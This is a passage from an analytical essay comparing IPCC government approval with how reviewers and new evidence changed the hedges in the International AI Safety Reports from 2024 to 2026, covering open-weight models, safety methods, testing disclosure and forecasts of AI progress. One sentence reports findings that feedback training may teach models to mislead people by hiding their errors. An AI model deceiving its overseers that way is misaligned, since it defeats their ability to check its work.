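| Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty | Had limited effects on global emissions, for three stated reasons | "Offers lessons", including on environmental effectiveness | Medium evidence, low agreement (both versions) |
| Regional initiatives | Limited impact so far, except in deeply integrated areas such as the EU | Limited impact so far | Medium confidence (both versions) |
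| Links between climate policies | Could help cut emissions | Could help cut emissions and adapt to climate change | Medium evidence, medium agreement (both versions) |
| Kyoto's market for emission credits | Mixed environmental effectiveness, for four stated reasons | Deleted | Medium evidence, medium agreement (deleted too) |

In the first three rows, the label stayed the same while the claim changed. "Low agreement" made sense when the claim was that the Kyoto Protocol had achieved little, because scholars can dispute that. It makes hardly any sense next to the claim that the Protocol "offers lessons", which few people would deny. In the third row, the claim was also broadened to include adaptation, while the stated evidence stayed the same. Calibrated language does make it hard to change a hedge unnoticed, as supporters of government approval argue, but someone who compared only the labels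 in these two texts would conclude that little had changed.

The objections to one sentence can be traced back to written comments submitted before the meeting. *The Politics of Approval* reproduces a comment from an unnamed government asking the authors to delete a statement that Kyoto did not regulate the emissions of developing countries, "which have grown rapidly". Another comment asked them to specify that emissions had grown rapidly for the group as a whole, since this was not true of every country in it. That qualification was warranted, but the authors kept a nearly identical sentence in their draft of 7 April without adding it. Five days later the whole sentence was gone. It might have been lost anyway, but the more precise version would have been easier to defend.

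Stavins and the co-chairs agree on most of the facts. In their reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), the co-chairs confirmed that text was removed because governments were unlikely to approve it. They stressed that the authors had agreed to the remaining text and that the chapters and the longer Technical Summary were unaffected. Stavins had said the same about the chapters. In a later post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he added that the deleted passages conflicted with governments' negotiating positions, but that governments had not questioned their scientific validity.

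### The exchange in *Science*

That July, the journal *Science* published three articles by people involved in the Berlin report. David Victor and two co-authors complained that "a small number of countries can block findings" that many scientists consider robust. Victor told National Geographic (2014) that ideally there would be a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists.

Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, and Jan Minx replied that the authors' involvement had kept the summary consistent with the full report. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer rejected the joke that it had become a summary "by policymakers". He wanted scientists to act as mapmakers who set out routes to different climate goals, and politicians to choose among them. This does not really answer Victor, because a summary can be accurate and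 still omit important parts of the full report.

Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha defended having governments approve the summary. They argued that shielding it from governments would make it less relevant to policy, and that approval is what distinguishes IPCC reports from "any number of technical reports", according to the abstract of SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*.

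This has some merit, because the draft was also political to some degree. *The Politics of Approval* calculates that 14 countries supplied 60% of the people who drafted the summaries in the two most recent assessments, with about a third coming from the United States, Germany and Britain alone. Countries can be sorted in ways other than by current income, and governments with few authors had little chance to contest that choice before the final rounds. China's written comments asked for more on cumulative emissions and emissions per person. Deleting the income-group figures met the complaint but left readers with less information, when printing the requested figures next to them would have met it and added information.

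### Counting the changes

The three meetings were chosen because they were contentious, so they can't show what government review usually does. Mach and colleagues compared the draft sent to governments with the published version for all eight summaries in the assessments of 2007 and 2013–14. Every summary got longer, by between 17% and 53%.

Deletions were concentrated in the two most contentious meetings. For every 100 words added to the Brussels summary, 47 were cut, compared with 33 for Berlin and between 7 and 17 for the other six summaries. Mach and colleagues suggest that political tension may have led to the deletions, or that the summary authors may have rewritten so much beforehand that delegates arrived irritated.

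Passages on sensitive subjects usually grew. One on the apparent pause in warming went from 54 to 128 words, and one on the economic costs of climate change from 113 to 259. The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. This 66% cut is smaller than Stavins's figure, probably because he started from a later draft. A box about the climate treaty's central objective stayed in one 2014 summary and grew by a third, but a similar box was dropped from the Synthesis Report later that year. The subject alone therefore does not decide the outcome, and how delegates organise may also matter. *The Politics of Approval* cites 2021 research by Kari De Pryck, which observed that countries at approval sessions partly coordinate in the same blocs as in the climate talks.

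Mach and colleagues classified every change to Working Group II's 2014 summary by purpose. They found 886 revisions, 598 made by the summary's authors after reading governments' written comments and 288 made at the meeting itself. Each revision could have two purposes, and the most common were clarity and scientific rigour. The category closest to hedging, "degree of qualification", made up only 5% of all purposes, but it applied to 89 of the 886 revisions, or one in ten. At the meeting it applied to 34 of 288, about one in eight.

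These numbers suggest that governments spend most of their effort on matters other than stated confidence. They don't show whether hedging increased or decreased, because the category totals combine hedges added with hedges removed. Word counts don't show this either, since a passage may grow because it gained an explanation or because it gained new doubts.

The classification is also open to bias, because Mach assigned the purposes herself, with Patrick Freeman checking them, and she and two of her three co-authors had edited the report. One of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group, and he called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. People who attended the meeting know the reasons for a change better than outsiders do, but they are also more likely to classify a concession as "clarity". It would help if someone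 with no part in the report recoded the team's published list of 288 changes from the meeting and recorded whether each made its claim firmer or softer.

In April 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* had made the opposite criticism of the same summary, claiming that the IPCC had "sexed up" the text compared with the full report. The IPCC (2014) replied that the newspaper's own examples proved the reverse.

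More recent evidence mostly concerns what findings cover rather than how confident they sound. *The Politics of Approval* finds that in the assessment completed in 2023, Saudi Arabia turned from questioning certainty to protecting fossil fuels. At the approval of the summary on cutting emissions, it intervened seven times to add the word "unabated", which would limit a statement to fuels burned without capturing the carbon. That summary grew from 31 pages to 53. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* quotes a journalist's account that Finland wanted the final synthesis to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and that Saudi objections kept the line out.

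Merner (2025), in *Delays and Disagreements*, wrote that as an observer at a 2025 IPCC meeting in Hangzhou she had seen "the weakening of scientific language." She works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the meeting was held to plan the next assessment, not to approve a finished summary. There appears to be no newer count as large as Mach's.

### Whose caution is it?

A cautious sentence in an approved summary may have been just as cautious before governments reviewed it. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They pointed to cases in which the IPCC had predicted less change than later occurred, and suggested that scientists value restraint so much that, when in doubt, they choose the less alarming estimate. If they are right, giving scientists sole control of the wording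 would not remove this bias.

Madrid illustrates the difference. According to the IPCC's *Detection of Climate Change and Attribution of Causes*, a chapter of its next assessment, uncertainties in natural climate variability and other factors kept the 1995 report from a stronger conclusion. That caution came from the scientists, who gave reasons that later research could address. Two oil exporters, whose delegates worked closely with an industry lobby group, asked for the word "preliminary". But the source of a hedge does not determine whether it is accurate. If the pattern studies had been preliminary, Saudi Arabia's request would have been correct even though it was self-interested.

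A fairly simple way to check whether governments added a hedge is to look for it in the underlying chapter, which they do not negotiate. Most of the cautious language that Herrando-Pérez and co-authors counted in the 2013 physical science report is therefore probably the scientists' own. The narrow range for sea-level rise in the 2007 report, which Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised, also reflected the scientists' choice of models.

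The check fails when authors see an objection coming. *Changing climate change* gives an example in its study of the "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide the world can emit before passing a given temperature. The scientists writing the relevant chapter had learned from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the idea, and they prepared their sentences with that resistance in mind. When governments met in September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage, which was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. By then it had grown from 145 words to 275.

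The threat of a veto seems to have made the writers more careful here, but it could lead others to leave out a finding they expect governments to block. No published comment or draft would record that decision, so the written record probably understates governments' influence.

### What carries over to AI

The IPCC cases suggest that an AI summary needing governments' consent would probably keep most of its probability words. Governments would be more likely to remove findings that sort countries into groups or judge their policies. They might readily accept a statement that AI agents can find software vulnerabilities, but they would be much more likely to remove a chart showing which countries' companies built the models used in cyberattacks, or an assessment of whether voluntary safety commitments had worked.

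Published confidence labels would not prevent this. Suppose the authors of an AI summary drafted the following:

> Voluntary commitments have had little effect on how companies test their models (medium evidence, low agreement).

After a long night, delegates might approve this instead:

> Voluntary commitments offer lessons for the testing of models (medium evidence, low agreement).

Readers of the second version could not tell that anyone had doubted the commitments. Publishing the authors' last draft next to the approved text would fix this by letting people compare the claims as well as the confidence labels. In 2014 the public learned what had been cut mainly because angry authors published it.

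In Madrid, two countries faced dozens of others, and the summary did not need their enthusiastic support. Their isolation helped protect the text, but isolation would protect an AI summary less well. Only a few states host the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and a summary that the United States or China disowned would lose much of its value as a shared account. Other delegations would have a strong reason to give way. Because the host states are rivals, one may sometimes defend a sentence that the other wants removed, but neither has much reason to defend a finding that embarrasses both.

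Governments often check a new draft against the previous summary, as Saudi Arabia did in 1995 when it quoted the 1990 finding. This habit is more dangerous in AI because the field changes faster. Even in climate science, the old finding had become a poor guide within five years, and in AI that can happen within one. The length of programming task that AI agents could reliably complete roughly tripled between two editions of Bengio's report, so a delegate who insisted on the previous year's wording would be defending a figure that was far too low. Old wording could also overstate a weakness that developers have since fixed.

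Stavins advised readers to ignore the summary and use the chapters, which governments had not edited. For an AI report, that advice would be good for a few months, until the chapters were out of date. But if governments deleted a finding from an annual report, its authors could propose it again the next year, while IPCC authors have to wait for the next assessment.

Governments would also not share equally in giving consent. *The Politics of Approval* finds that of 177 countries that attended at least one approval of a synthesis report, 104 sent a single delegate on average. About 30 governments do most of the talking. A lone delegate without technical support can't easily tell whether a hedge is warranted, and few governments have many specialists in advanced AI. Those that do would probably include the governments whose companies the summary assesses.

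## What companies and civil society changed in the AI reports

Companies and civil society groups can comment on the International AI Safety Report, but they cannot block it. Good reviewers catch claims that go beyond the evidence, but reviewers with a stake in the subject may also persuade the writers to drop sound claims. Bengio excluded companies from the interim report and included them in the next edition, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how their comments changed the text.

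### From no companies to 18

In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio explained that he had excluded private-sector representatives "to avoid conflicts of interest". However, Japan's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, which commented on the full draft, worked for Sony Group. Bengio also wrote that he had taken input from only "a very limited set of civil society organisations". The acknowledgements name four, all based in the UK.

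The same note argued for including companies because they had driven most of the recent advances and the report cited their research on risk anyway. Bengio therefore invited companies and civil society to submit evidence for the full report. They eventually reviewed the text as well.

For the 2025 edition, Bengio lists 14 companies and 19 civil society bodies. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu, but not OpenAI. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues name 18 companies, including OpenAI but not Zhipu or any other Chinese company. The civil society list grew to 30, though the category is loose enough to include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies.

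Civil society also took part in writing the 2026 report, as five of the 30 bodies, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, had staff among the writers. No writer is listed as working for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft, but the big developers may have contributed informally. The list of informal reviewers, which gives no affiliations, includes James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind. If they were among the specialists who read early drafts, they saw the chapters while the writers could still easily restructure them.

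The lists don't show who chose the reviewers. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page about that edition, names four Australian contributors from industry and civil society. The government's page on the 2025 edition also names four, out of 33 reviewers worldwide. The government did not necessarily pick the people it names. Four of 33 is a lot for a country with no leading AI developer. That would make sense if panel members had suggested people from their own countries, but the Australians may equally have volunteered after Bengio's invitation.

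### Seven passages before and after

Companies care a good deal about what governments read in the report about open-weight models, safety techniques and companies' own risk management. Open-weight models, which the interim report mostly called "open-source", are models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The "marginal risk" of an open-weight model is the risk that releasing it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or an internet search.

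| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | Change | New evidence given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging open models | Misuse risk "depends on a model's marginal risk" | "High-level consensus" on using marginal risk | Firmer | Three references |
| Recalling open models | "No practical way" to erase a faulty model | "No way to implement a wholesale rollback" | Hardly any | None needed |
| Safety methods overall | None provides "strong assurances or guarantees" | "In many cases" the best have "highly significant limitations" | Softer | No |
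| Attacks on safeguards | Attackers can "typically" weaken them | Attackers "can still" get around them | Firmer | No |
| Testing before release | Common, "though not universally adhered to" | "It has become common practice" | Firmer | No count of companies |
| Companies' capability thresholds | "More work is needed" on whether they keep risk acceptable | "Not a full risk assessment" | One caveat replaced by another | No |
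| Competitive pressure on companies | Fast releases, "potentially at the cost of thorough risk management" | "In some circumstances" companies may invest less in it | Softer | No |

The third, fourth and seventh rows compare the executive summaries, which have no references, so "no" in those rows means only that the summary itself gives no new evidence.

The table leaves out the biggest change on open models. In 2024 Bengio stated that the report did not assess their overall impact, and in 2025 they had their own section. Judging these models by marginal risk means setting aside any harm that people could do without them. That suits Meta, whose Llama models appear throughout the section, and Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. But the writers didn't need Meta to tell them about marginal risk, because the idea was already in the interim report, before any company had reviewed a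 draft. Rishi Bommasani, who was in the writing group for both editions, was also the lead author of the source for the new section's table of release options.

The 2025 section also includes warnings that a company releasing open models would be unlikely to request. Bengio cites several studies that link open image generators to a significant increase in sexual abuse imagery. He also warns of a "boiling frog" problem. If ten successive releases each raise the chance of some attack by one percentage point, no single release looks alarming, but the chance ends up ten points higher. Although experts agree on how to measure the risk, Bengio writes that most current research "does not evaluate the marginal risk of open models".

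One sentence in favour of openness deserved a stronger hedge. Bengio cites an estimate that €1 billion invested in open source software in the EU in 2018 had an economic impact of €65–95 billion, and adds that a "similar impact might be expected" from open-weight AI under an open source licence. This applies a result about one technology to another, and the word "might" is the only sign of that. However, the next few sentences explain how open release can strengthen the dominance of the companies that do it.

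### Softer headline, firmer details

On safety techniques, the summary's heading became softer, but some of the text under it became firmer. The 2024 heading said that no known method gave strong assurances against harm. The 2025 heading, which a developer would probably prefer, limits the problem to "many cases", though the summary also notes that AI lacks the quantitative guarantees of other safety-critical fields.

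The same developer would like the other changes less. In 2024 Bengio wrote that current methods "have not reliably prevented" even overtly harmful outputs "in real-world contexts". The 2025 version states that no current method "can" reliably prevent them, which changes a record of past failure into a general claim about what the methods can do. Bengio also added, citing recent evidence, that training on human feedback, the main method companies use to make their models behave, may teach models to mislead people by making errors harder to spot.

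One addition to the 2025 summary reads like a response to a company comment. Both editions criticise companies for sharing too little information with outsiders, but the 2025 summary adds that companies "cite a mixture of commercial concerns and safety concerns" as their reasons. If a company asked for this, the writers handled it well, because they attributed the reasons to the companies and still said in the next sentence that the secrecy makes it harder for others to help manage risks.

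### The clause that went missing

The least defensible change concerns testing before release. In 2024 Bengio wrote that it was common practice, "though not universally adhered to", to test models for "some dangerous capabilities". The 2025 sentence has neither qualification. It cites two references, which the same section gives as examples of a model card and a system card, the documents in which developers publish test results. The two references are evidence that some developers test their models, but not of how many do.

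Suppose 12 of 20 developers test their models before release. Both versions of the sentence would be true, but the 2024 version would be much more useful to a hospital buying from one of the other eight, because it would at least prompt the hospital to ask whether the model had been tested.

The report still expresses this doubt, but several pages later. Under the heading "Gaps and opportunities", Bengio writes that most of the efforts described are "not yet validated, standardised, or widely used", and that they vary across leading companies. That section also covers the question of whether capability thresholds keep risk acceptable, but only as part of a broader gap in the evidence on whether risk management works in practice. As in the UN panel's passages on elections and jobs, the caveat is correct but appears far from the claim it limits.

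The passage also illustrates the use of thresholds with one company's promise to add layers of defence if a model could significantly help people make weapons of mass destruction. The source is the company's own document, which is fair evidence of what the company intends but doesn't show whether the defences would work. The sentence presents the promise as a commitment.

The changes to the wording on competitive pressure are harder to interpret. Companies would welcome the new words "in some circumstances". But the 2025 summary also describes governments neglecting risk management to compete with each other, which ministries are unlikely to have requested. The simplest explanation is that the writers thought that claim was true.

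### Too many things changed at once

None of these changes can be attributed to a company. The writers had more time for the full report, and newer research. The writing team, including the lead writer but not the scientific lead, also grew from 16 people to 29, so any of the 13 newcomers could have reworded a passage for their own reasons.

Civil society became involved at the same time as the companies, so comparing the two texts cannot separate their effects. The 2025 section on risk management gained an entry on protecting whistleblowers, who can report dangers inside companies that keep their research secret, and a passage calling human rights impact assessments highly relevant to AI. Both additions look like requests from civil society, but Ireland's panel nominee had also asked for rights assessments, and any of the new writers might have done the same.

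The seven passages are also a poor sample, because they come from subjects on which companies have something to gain, and writers may drop hedges everywhere when they revise. A better test would compare sentences on those subjects with sentences in which companies have no stake. If three in ten sentences lost a hedge in both groups, company comments would be an unlikely explanation, but if the figures were five in ten for the first group and one in ten for the second, the difference would warrant investigation. Anyone could do this count with the published editions, though matching the sentences would take patience because the writers restructured the report.

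The comparison shows that involving companies did not make the report kinder to them throughout. Some of the changes would please developers, including the softer heading on safety methods and the missing clause on testing, but others would annoy them.

### What would verify "no influence"?

The UK government's claim that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition conflicts with Bengio's account. In the introduction, he writes that extensive feedback from scientists, companies, civil society and policymakers "has strongly informed the writing of the present report". In the foreword, he thanks the industry and civil society reviewers for making the report more comprehensive.

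There is nothing shameful in reviewers influencing the reports, since they would otherwise have wasted their time. It would be worth checking whether any company or government obtained a change that the evidence did not support.

An outsider could check what companies and civil society changed only with the kind of records the IPCC publishes. The UK government's page has the report and translations of its summary into five languages, but no comments, drafts or replies, and it doesn't point to them elsewhere. Companies might object that they comment more frankly in private, or that a comment could reveal unreleased work. The Secretariat could largely address these objections by redacting confidential details and publishing the rest a few months after the report.

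An easier option is to have someone trusted read the records and report on them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose authors had financial or institutional interests to declare, went through roughly this kind of review at RAND, the American research organisation. The reviewers read the authors' disclosure statement before they began, and had to disclose their own relationships. They had to judge whether the design of the interviews, workshops and scoring could favour outcomes that benefited the parties with conflicts of interest, and whether the recommendations were proportionate to the evidence. RAND's reviewers judged a completed paper, but a reviewer of Bengio's report would also need to see the comments.

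The result could fit in one paragraph. An invented example:

Companies made 300 comments, and the writers accepted 120. Of the accepted comments, 70 softened a claim, 20 made one firmer and 30 did neither. The writers could point to published evidence for all but five of the 90 changes that made a claim softer or firmer.

Readers would then know that the remaining disputes concern five sentences, and could ask to see them. The UK government's assurance would become unnecessary.

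### Stars for company research

Companies also influence the report through the studies it cites, but the writers have a published safeguard for this. The interim report stars each reference that an AI company published, and each preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) with at least half its authors at AI companies. The stars appear next to the reference numbers in the text, so readers can see when a claim about a model relies on its maker's own account. The 2025 edition does the same.

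The star is a good idea because it tells readers something about a claim's source without changing the claim. A company's finding may be correct, and sometimes only the company has the data. Without the star, the writers would have to either leave such findings out or present them like any others.

However, the rule misses some research that companies wrote or paid for. Bengio refers to "OpenAI's GPT-3", but the reference has no star, presumably because the paper came out at an academic conference and was no longer a preprint. The reference to the GPT-4 technical report does have one. Peer review can catch errors, but it doesn't remove a company's interest in the result. The definition doesn't mention university research that a company paid for, and a preprint with four company authors out of ten needs no star. The executive summaries have no references, so the many officials who read only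 the summary never see the stars.

A star also doesn't show where a company's comment changed a sentence. The writers could mark those sentences with a symbol and the company's name, but they would need good records of who asked for what.

### The topics that left in 2026

The largest change in 2026 was that Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which excluded bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. This was something of a reversal, because Bengio had written in 2024 that the next report would discuss the environment in greater detail.

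When a topic leaves a report, its hedges go too, including some that still matter. The 2025 summary had these:

- **Copyright.** Legal uncertainty was leading AI companies to share less about their training data, which made outside safety research harder.
- **Privacy.** Researchers had found no evidence of widespread privacy violations associated with general-purpose AI.
- **Bias.** Ways of reducing it involved trade-offs with accuracy and privacy.
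- **Environment.** The growth in energy, water and raw materials used for AI showed "no clear indication of slowing", although developers were using computing power more efficiently.

The most serious omission from the 2026 edition is the point about copyright. It explains why outsiders know so little about these systems, so it is relevant to the evidence on almost every other risk. The 2026 edition also leaves out the point about privacy, which was reassuring.

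The narrower scope can also make a report look less certain even if the science hasn't changed. If a report covers ten topics, four with solid evidence and six without, and then drops three of the solid ones and one of the others, the share of topics with weak evidence rises from 60% to 83%. Something like this may have happened in 2026, since bias and privacy violations were among the harms that Bengio had called "already well established" a year earlier. A fair comparison of hedges in the two editions would include only the topics that appear in both.

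It is not clear who wanted the change. Bengio and colleagues don't say whom they consulted or what anyone asked for. Companies had a motive, because copyright and energy use expose them to lawsuits and local opposition. Shutterstock, which licenses images and had the clearest interest in copyright of any reviewer, was on the 2025 list of reviewers but not the 2026 one. It may have left because the topic was dropped, so its absence doesn't show who removed the topic. Governments and safety researchers also had reasons to prefer a shorter report.

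Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for the narrower scope. They say that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that the UN panel can cover the broader concerns. The second reason may have come late, since the planning phase for the 2026 edition ended in July 2025 and UN member states did not agree to create their panel until the end of August, although negotiations were well under way by then. Bengio and colleagues also quote the Bletchley summit declaration, which singled out risks at the frontier. But as they acknowledge, the declaration also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy, so it would have supported the old scope equally well.

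## How the reports' uncertainty about AI progress changed from 2024 to 2026

The reports have kept covering the speed of AI progress while adding and dropping other topics, so it is a good subject for comparing how they express uncertainty. It also affects most of the risks they cover, because a government with twenty years to prepare for capable AI agents is much better placed than one with three. In May 2024 the writers described experts as divided over the speed of progress, but by February 2026 they had replaced this description with a list of possible futures.

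### One claim in five texts

The wordings below come from the executive summaries, except for the October 2025 Key Update, which has a page of highlights instead.

| Text | Wording on the pace of progress | Kind of hedge | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | Some experts think a slowdown "by far most likely", others think extremely rapid progress "possible or likely" | Stated disagreement | Training compute growing about 4x a year |
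| Bengio, January 2025 | "Anything from slow to extremely rapid" | Range | Expert-level results on some science and programming tests |
| Bengio, October 2025 | "Significant improvements" so far, with no forecast | Remarks on the quality of evidence | In a year, tasks that AI completes half the time went from 18 minutes to over 2 hours |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | "Plausible" that progress to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue, or accelerate dramatically | List of outcomes, with examples of causes | In a year, tasks that AI completes reliably went from under 10 minutes to about half an hour |
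| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | "Rapid, and in some areas accelerating" so far, with much longer tasks "soon" if the rate continues | Condition | Length of some software tasks doubling every four to seven months |

The first change, between the 2024 and 2025 summaries, was only in the opening highlights. In the body of both, Bengio wrote that experts "variously support the possibility" of AI advancing slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. An official who read only the highlights would have learned in 2024 that some experts were almost sure of a slowdown, but in 2025 that slow progress was one possibility. Neither summary gives the number of experts on each side, so readers can't tell whether the sceptics had changed their minds or the writers had shortened the sentence.

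New evidence could explain the change. In 2024 the disagreement was about whether companies could sustain rapid progress by scaling, which means training models with ever more data and compute, or would need new breakthroughs. By January 2025 companies were also trying inference scaling, in which a trained model uses more compute on each problem. Anyone who had expected a slowdown because bigger training runs would stop producing enough improvement now had a reason to be less sure.

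The Key Update has no forecast of the overall pace of AI progress because Bengio wrote it to cover what had changed since January, so the missing forecast is not a sign of confidence. Its hedges are about the present, such as the remark that success rates on realistic workplace tasks "remain low".

### From two camps to a list

The 2024 highlight describes two groups of experts, one of which holds its view strongly. The 2026 summary lists three outcomes but doesn't show which groups of experts expect each one. Bengio and colleagues kept the disagreement in the chapter on future capabilities, where they write that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely", so officials who read only the summary will miss it.

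The list leaves out the probabilities, and it also doesn't show whether the experts disagree with each other or are each unsure. Suppose ten of twenty experts give a slowdown a 90% chance, and the other ten give dramatic acceleration a 90% chance. At least ten of them are badly wrong, so a ministry should ask each group what result would change its mind, then look for that result. If all twenty give each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance, the ministry can do little except prepare for all three.

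The list also has advantages. It gives a date, 2030, whereas the slowdown described in 2024 had none, so nobody could show that the slowdown had failed to arrive. It includes people who expect progress to continue at its current pace, whom the 2024 highlight leaves out. Bengio and colleagues give examples of what could change that pace, such as shortages of data or energy, which could slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research, which could accelerate it. Naming causes helps officials, who can track electricity supply more easily than expert opinion.

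Another drawback is that the phrase "current rates" ties the list to a moving baseline. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines about 40 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into a single scale. In a chart that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adapted from Epoch, the best systems gained 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and 15.3 points a year after that. If the gain fell back to 8 points in 2027, it would count as a slowdown under the 2026 wording, even though progress would be as fast as it was in the years before the interim report, when Bengio called it rapid.

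### The Chair's late note

In January 2025, Bengio changed the stated uncertainty in a different way, by using his authority as Chair to add the note on OpenAI's o3 model. The note includes a chart of notable models' scores on four benchmarks from June 2023 to December 2024. Two of the benchmarks test mathematics, one abstract reasoning and one software engineering.

Scores on FrontierMath, the more advanced of the two mathematics tests, give an idea of how fast AI was improving. The best systems scored under 2% when the test came out in 2024, according to Bengio and colleagues. The UN panel puts the top score in January 2025 at 19%.

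Bengio left the range "slow to extremely rapid" unchanged, although he did not mention a slowdown in the note. Readers therefore got the old range along with new evidence for its upper end.

He also made the update easy to find. In the key findings, a dagger pointing to the note marks the statements on current capabilities, future progress and the evidence dilemma. Another in the executive summary marks the sentence on why experts disagree about the pace of progress. This deals with Oppenheimer's complaint about caveats too far from the claims they limit.

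The note relied on OpenAI's tests of its own model, and Bengio acknowledged that nobody could yet "confirm nor rule out" major new risks. He also didn't tell readers how far to adjust the report's risk assessments, so someone reading the section on cyberattacks knew it was slightly out of date but not which sentences now understated the risk.

Bengio's main technical suggestion, that inference scaling might help overcome earlier limitations, held up well. By October 2025 he was attributing much of the year's improvement to inference scaling and new training methods. If he had waited for the Key Update, readers would have learned of the possibility about nine months later.

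### Four futures from the OECD

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues worked with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, on four scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
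| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that remember relevant facts and correct some of their own errors | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Work as expert collaborators on many computer-based tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, and revise their own strategies | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

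The scenarios make the stated uncertainty much easier to use. A hospital manager can plan for software that needs a person to check every result, but "slow" progress is too vague to plan for. It also helps that the scenarios describe how each future could come about. The first, for example, could result from diminishing returns on larger training runs, a drop in investment or the lack of a major breakthrough.

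The executive summary combines the first two scenarios into the phrase "slow or plateau". The difference between them would matter to the hospital manager, because only in the second scenario can the systems correct some of their own errors on longer tasks.

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but assign them no probabilities. They may have had good reason not to, if the experts had no basis for a number. However, readers tend to give equal weight to the items on an unweighted list, so presenting the scenarios in four boxes of similar length makes a stall look about as likely as continued progress, whether or not any of the experts thought so.

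### Forecasts with numbers attached

Bengio and colleagues did include probabilities elsewhere in the chapter, some from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. Its experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In their median scenario, AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They also expected driverless vehicles to still be in limited use by then.

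In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024, or three times the earlier pace. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues don't specify whose estimate this was, but it was presumably the superforecasters', since the experts' median was already 20%.

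Under the IPCC's vocabulary, a 20% chance is "unlikely" and an 8% chance is "very unlikely". The executive summary describes dramatic acceleration only as "plausible", the same word it uses for progress at current rates. The event that the two groups forecast is not identical to dramatic acceleration, and a pilot study is thin evidence. The writers still had numbers for something close to their most alarming outcome, but a reader of the summary would not know that both groups thought it improbable.

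The two medians also restore some of the information that the list left out. They show that two groups disagreed and by how much, but not how much opinions varied within each group.

### How fast is the current rate?

Bengio and colleagues give a firmer forecast on the assumption that the trend continues. They write that by 2030 AI systems would complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days. They base this on the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a given rate. At an 80% success rate, that length had doubled about every seven months for six years.

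The October 2025 Key Update already contained a sign of something faster. Bengio reported that at 50% success the time horizon had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. This is about 2.7 doublings, or one every four and a half months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI later published a similar figure of 4.6 months for the period since October 2024, compared with 6.6 months before. Starting from half an hour at the beginning of 2026, the two rates lead to very different places:

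| Doubling time | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 58 hours (about 7 working days) | 190 hours (about 5 working weeks) |
| 4.6 months | 690 hours (about 4 working months) | 4,200 hours (about 2 working years) |

The faster rate comes from a shorter period and may not hold at 80% success, so the lower row is not a better forecast than the upper one. But the two forecasts are far apart, and Bengio and colleagues gave only the seven-month rate. They were very cautious about whether the trend would continue but much less so about its rate. The UN panel's "four to seven months" expresses the uncertainty better because readers can calculate both forecasts from it.

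The upper row also shows how two task lengths in the 2026 chapter can be compatible. The projection from METR's data is for tasks lasting days, while the OECD scenario of continued progress has AI doing tasks that take a month. At a seven-month doubling time, tasks lasting days fit the start of 2030 and month-long tasks fit the end.

Two other numbers in the chapter, both for growth in training compute by 2030, are harder to reconcile because they differ about 25-fold with no explanation. Bengio and colleagues write that training compute has grown about 5x a year and could be roughly 3,000 times today's level if this continues until 2030. Their summary of the same chapter gives 125-fold growth by 2030. Growing 5x a year gives a 125-fold increase after three years and a 3,125-fold increase after five, so the writers may have used different starting dates.

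Algorithmic efficiency, the performance developers get from a given amount of compute, is a rare case where the range became wider. The 2024 interim report put the yearly gain at 1.5x to 3x, and the 2026 edition puts it at 2x to 6x. The new range expresses more uncertainty, but it is also higher. The estimated yearly increase in effective computing power, which combines algorithmic efficiency with growth in compute, went from 6–12x to 10–30x. The 2026 edition attributes the new efficiency range to a 2024 study, which may have been available for the interim report too.

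### Has progress slowed?

By mid-2026, the available measurements did not show the slowdown that some experts had thought "by far most likely". Epoch's index was rising nearly twice as fast as before April 2024, and METR's time horizon was doubling almost 50% faster than before October 2024. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 expert-level questions, rose from 26% in August 2025 to 45% in spring 2026. These results already count against the OECD's first scenario, in which progress stalls after 2025.

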